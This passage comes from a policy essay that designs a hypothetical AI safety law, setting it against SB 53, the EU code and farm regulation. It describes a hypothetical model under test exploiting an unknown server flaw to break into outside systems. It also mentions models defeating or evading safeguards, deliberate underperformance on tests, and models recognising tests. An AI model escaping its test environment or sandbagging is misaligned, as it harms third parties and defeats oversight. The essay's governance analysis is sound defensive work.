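The legislators require each framework to state, for each danger, a measurable level of ability that triggers action, the safeguard that follows, who decides, and what happens if a test is inconclusive. This is more specific than SB 53, which lists topics and leaves the substance to developers, but less prescriptive than writing particular tests and safeguards into the law.

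The first three requirements resemble the European Commission's code, under which developers define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. The fourth is a response to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had no definitive test for one of the abilities that mattered. The main reason for requiring this much is the experience with the EU's greening rules, which most farmers could follow without changing anything.

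The drawback is that the office has to judge whether each threshold and safeguard is good enough. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can do this better than they can write detailed rules, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. American meat inspectors couldn't judge the plans they enforced, and the office might have the same problem.

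The legislators therefore write a few specific rules at the start, on keeping records, reporting incidents and isolating dangerous tests. Both proposals allow for such rules. Coglianese and Crum give the example of requiring a chatbot to offer crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

Small developers could save money by starting from a template. METR (2025) has published one for the EU code, with example wording that anyone may copy. A template also makes it easier to comply only on paper, so the office lets developers copy the structure but rejects any copied thresholds they can't justify for their own models.

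### One safeguard, two clauses

After the break-in at Hugging Face, politicians and companies proposed audits, testing standards and evaluators inside laboratories. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that none of these deals with how developers isolate their test environments, which is where the failure occurred. The invented law requires a clause on exactly that. Birch's lawyers might offer this one:

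> Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, Birch will take appropriate steps to secure the test environment, and will monitor tests where feasible.

The office could send it back and ask for something closer to this:

> Birch will not test the hacking ability of any model, released or unreleased, unless its head of security has confirmed in writing that:
>
> 1. the test environment has no connections to other computers except those listed in the test record;
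> 2. in the past 90 days, a team from outside the research department has tried to break out through every listed connection, and Birch has closed every route it found; and
> 3. a named person will be on duty throughout, and will stop the test within 15 minutes of any alert about an unlisted connection.
>
> If a condition fails, or Birch cannot confirm it, the test stops until Birch meets the condition. Nobody at Birch may waive this clause.

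Now suppose Birch tests an unreleased model with its usual safeguards reduced. The test environment can reach one outside server, which supplies software. At 2.10 on the third night, the model uses a previously unknown flaw in that server to enter another company's computers. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an engineer reads it at 9.00.

| | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| What Birch must do | Whatever it considers appropriate | List the server, try to break out through it, and keep someone on duty all night |
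| What Birch could claim afterwards | Its steps were appropriate, and it wasn't feasible to watch the test overnight | Nobody knew of the flaw, so the break-out team wasn't at fault for missing it |
| What an auditor would see | A memo approving the environment | The list of connections, the team's report, the duty roster, and an alert that nobody acted on for almost seven hours |
| Likely finding | No violation | Violation of the third condition |

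The strong clause permits a firm to be surprised by an unknown flaw, so Birch's claim is fair on that point. But the clause forbids leaving the alert unanswered, and the auditor can establish that breach from two timestamps.

The strong clause is expensive because a week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees once holidays are included. Dogwood might run its tests only in office hours, but a test that needs a week of continuous running would then take more than four weeks. Birch could also satisfy the second condition with an incompetent team, so an auditor has to repeat some of the attempts. Fifteen minutes may also be far too long for a faster model, and Birch could then use the precise number as an excuse for doing too little.

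### Which developers to cover

Under SB 53's thresholds, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Fir would have the full duties, Dogwood would have lighter ones and Elm would have none. Elm's model can do as much damage as Cedar's, so the reasoning that made it tolerable to exempt some hog farms doesn't apply to Elm.

The legislators drop the revenue limit. They cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or whose model matches a covered one on tests that the office chooses. The second condition covers Elm. A threshold of 10^25 operations, which the EU uses, would include Elm without testing, but also many weaker models.

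Testing for ability has two drawbacks. Elm can't be sure before training whether the law will apply. It could also tune its model to do badly on the tests, so the office needs the power to run its own.

The number of covered models will also grow. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An office that can manage six developers might be overwhelmed by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to be ready to replace operations as the measure, as well as raise the threshold, so the law lets the office do both after public consultation.

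### Lighter treatment for similar models

Fir's smaller models raise the question of whether every release needs a full assessment. The European Commission's code gives lighter treatment to a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a developer compares with a reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
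- the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences; and
- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the evaluation it skipped.

The exemption could save a lot of work. Suppose the six developers release 30 models a year, 20 of them close variants of earlier ones. The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a team of four would spend 80 person-days on each model and 2,400 on all 30. If evaluators fully assess only the ten new models and four randomly chosen variants, the total falls to 1,120 person-days.

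The invented law adopts the exemption with two changes. Under the EU code, a model already on the market before the code's publication can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. This resembles the American exemption for wetlands that farmers drained before 1985, but an old model is a poor benchmark if nobody assessed it properly, so the invented law accepts only fully assessed models as references.

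Developers must also compare each variant with the assessed model, not with another variant. If each variant could score 2 percent higher than the last, the tenth could score 22 percent higher than the assessed model.

The scheme includes random checks because nobody in New York knows how many employers wrongly consider themselves exempt from its rules on hiring software. Fir has to register each exemption claim with its test scores. Even so, 16 variants a year go without a full evaluation, and some may have weaker safeguards that the standard tests don't reveal.

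Developers may want a different kind of exemption, like the one in OpenAI's framework, for when a rival releases a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office allows such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. In the invented law, the developer must apply for a waiver, which lasts 90 days. If the office doesn't reply, the application is refused, unlike under the American farm rules. This prevents developers from exempting themselves, though one with a good case may lose time while it waits.

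### What the developer certifies

On the form, the developer reports which tests it ran and when, the results, which safeguards are active, and where it departed from its framework, rather than making a general statement that it followed the framework. Like the Massachusetts dry cleaners, a developer can answer "not yet" if it gives a date for fixing the problem.

Both the executive who approves the release and a risk officer who doesn't run research or product development must sign. The EU code recommends a similar separation, though the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified the measure on who is responsible for what as the part of the relevant commitment that most needs clarifying.

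The developer attaches evidence. Signatories of the European Commission's code send the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a badly designed test, but they rarely catch an uncommon failure. If 1 percent of outputs show a problem, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five will (0.99^5). Both the AI Office and the invented office can ask for more.

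Certificates also cover models that only the developer's staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders may struggle to verify reports on these models, and suggests templates to make the reports more uniform. The office accepts the format proposed in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which fits the rules of California, New York and the EU, so developers don't have to write four versions. Lawyers will still spend weeks narrowing statements that could later prove false, which will delay some releases.

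### Who does the checking

The office reviews each framework before the developer can release a model under it. Coglianese and Crum suggest that before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more nighttime testing. The office can manage six reviews, though they may delay a useful product.

In the invented scheme, an auditor then visits every developer once a year. The office assigns the auditor and a levy on developers funds the fee, because Gujarat's auditors were far more truthful when factories neither chose nor paid them. A second team repeats part of each audit, and a developer can object to an auditor who has a conflict of interest. The Cato Institute would rather let developers choose, and counts it as a strength of the White House accord that no government licence limits their choice.

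There may not be enough auditors. An early version of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The invented law starts audits sooner but at first only checks whether developers kept their promises. Reviews of whether those promises were adequate begin in the third year, and the public gets less assurance until then.

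The auditors also need access to the right version of the model. Under the European Commission's code, outside evaluators generally get free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The invented law copies both terms, even though sharing that version adds to the risk that someone will steal or misuse it.

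Employees may know things that no auditor finds. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects as whistleblowers. The invented law protects everyone who works on the models, including contractors. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and the office will have to spend time on them.

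### Penalties that fit six very different firms

A fixed maximum fine such as SB 53's $1 million means little to Alder. In the EU, by contrast, companies that ignore the rules on labelling AI content risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The invented law also caps fines at either a fixed amount, here $15 million, or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

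Birch's maximum penalty is $360 million. Suppose Birch would gain $60 million by skipping a safeguard. Suppose also that an audit is certain, that it has a 50 percent chance of finding the failure, and that the office waives a fifth of penalties. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × $360 million, or $144 million, so skipping the safeguard doesn't pay. If the maximum were $1 million, the expected penalty for one violation would be $400,000.

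Three percent of Dogwood's revenue is far below the $15 million minimum fine, so Dogwood would owe only the minimum, which its investors might willingly pay. The office can therefore also order a developer to stop a test or withdraw a model until the developer fixes the problem. A mistaken order could disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on Alder, so a developer can appeal to a judge within days.

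The office publishes a scale of fines, starting with small, nearly automatic ones for late documents, so that ordinary violators, unlike those in Gujarat, have something to fear. The scale halves the fine for a violation that the developer reports promptly and triples it for one that the developer hides, up to the legal maximum. Publishing it also addresses part of the Cato Institute's complaint about the White House accord, which doesn't define the government's sanctions or specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Under the invented law, a good audit doesn't protect a developer that misled the auditor. However, a published scale lets developers work out in advance which violations are worth the fine.

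### Incident reports and other evidence of results

The office sorts incidents by what the model did, without waiting for an injury.

| Event | When the developer reports it | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters outside systems without permission, or someone steals a model | Within two days | Calls the developer at once and warns others who may be at risk |
| A model defeats a safeguard but stays within the developer's systems | Within 15 days | Looks for similar cases at other developers |
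| A safeguard stops a model's attempt to cheat or get around a control | In a quarterly count, with the share of activity monitored | Reads a random sample of the logs |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that SB 53's clause on deception is the only one that covers events that haven't yet caused harm. Under the European Commission's broader code, developers report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The wording seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in. Filing a report under the code is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less reluctant to file one.

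The three levels keep serious cases from getting lost among minor attempts, but developers will argue about the boundary between them. They will also sometimes report something within two days that turns out to be trivial. The legislators accept this because a false alarm takes up only a few hours of an official's time.

The office collects figures on near-misses for six months before the duties begin, to serve as a baseline. It also records developers' predictions. The EU code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and the office can compare these estimates with what happens. Suppose Birch gives a 10 percent chance of crossing the next tier within a year, three years running, and crosses a tier each time. Its estimates were probably too low, since if they were sound this would happen about once in 1,000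 times. The office would learn that Birch underestimates its models without waiting for a disaster. Developers may respond by giving ranges too wide to be proved wrong.

### When to change the rules

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. If a law had required a particular test in 2025, developers might still be running it after their models had learned to recognise it. But leaving the rules alone also causes problems, as it did when erosion on American farms stopped falling.

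In the invented scheme, the office can turn a principle into a specific rule once auditors can test the practice reliably and two developers have used it for a year. A developer could try to block a rule it disliked by not adopting the practice, so the office can also rely on evidence from outside the six companies, such as a government laboratory's. Every specific rule expires after two years unless the office renews it. This will give lobbyists a new chance to influence the rule each time and make it harder for developers to plan.

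Developers also revise their own frameworks. The European Commission's code requires them to reassess the document every 12 months, or sooner if an event such as a near-miss casts doubt on it, and to log what they changed and why. The invented law lets a stricter promise take effect at once but gives the office 30 days to object to a weaker one. It also keeps every version in a public archive, which would expose the kind of undisclosed change that *Silent Revision* set out to measure. However, developers may hesitate to make a bold promise if they can't easily withdraw it.

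### Incumbents and false assurance

If the scheme costs each developer $20 million a year, Alder would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue and Cedar 2.2 percent, while Dogwood would have to ask its investors for the money. AI Central argues that audits and compliance teams favour large companies, and that the companies whose engineering led to the Hugging Face break-in have largely written the response to it. The Cato Institute points out that smaller companies had no part in negotiating the White House accord, though the accord's standards may eventually bind them.

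The invented law bases the audit levy on revenue and lets small developers use the office's own test environments. These measures reduce the advantage of size but don't remove it. Exempting Dogwood would help it more but would leave a model as dangerous as Birch's outside the law. The legislators accept some loss of competition to avoid that.

Other critics think schemes like this offer too little protection. Stanford Law School compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. *Position* (2026) argues that observing a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now want verified. If so, an honest auditor who reruns all of Birch's tests learns how the model behaves in tests but little about what it might do elsewhere. Customers who see that Birch passed its audit may still conclude its models are safe.

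This objection is hard to answer with current methods. The invented law bars developers from advertising an audit as proof of safety and requires every published audit to begin with a list of what the auditor couldn't test, though many customers won't read the list. A critic could reasonably conclude that such a law does harm if it takes the place of a stronger one, but the more demanding American state bills had failed by mid-2026, so the likely alternative was a weaker law or none.

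### How far the evidence from farms and factories carries over

Coglianese and Crum support their case with studies in which required plans reduced toxic releases and foodborne illness. Findings like these are better evidence of how people respond to incentives than of how large the effect would be for AI. An auditor who depends on a client for work has a similar temptation to be lenient in any industry. But we can't assume that planning would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same percentage as it reduced toxic releases.

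With only six firms, the invented office can audit every developer. A firm can't hope to avoid an audit, but it can still hope to pass one it should have failed. The compliance rate won't be meaningful, because one more or one fewer violator changes it by 17 percentage points. Officials will also get to know the same few executives, and may hope to work for them one day. The farmers' committees that waived their neighbours' penalties faced a similar difficulty, with much less money at stake.

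Rare disasters weaken the comparison more. A single careless developer could cause more harm than the other five prevent, and could never pay for the damage. The invented law therefore funds advance review, which would be wasteful for most farms. Coglianese and Crum also recommend stricter supervision of firms with bad records, but a developer could have a clean record until its first disaster.

AI models also change faster than farmland, so the finding that farmers kept their improvements for 15 years is little reason to expect the same from AI developers. A conservation plan from 1995 could still protect a field in 2012 because the slope and soil had hardly changed, but a framework written for one model may be wrong for the next.

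Finally, the conservation service often knew at least as much about soil as farmers did, while AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. The EU has tried to narrow this gap by appointing a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A single state would struggle to recruit as many. The state's office can still put the burden of proof on the developer and withhold approval of a threshold until its reviewers understand why the developer considers the threshold safe.
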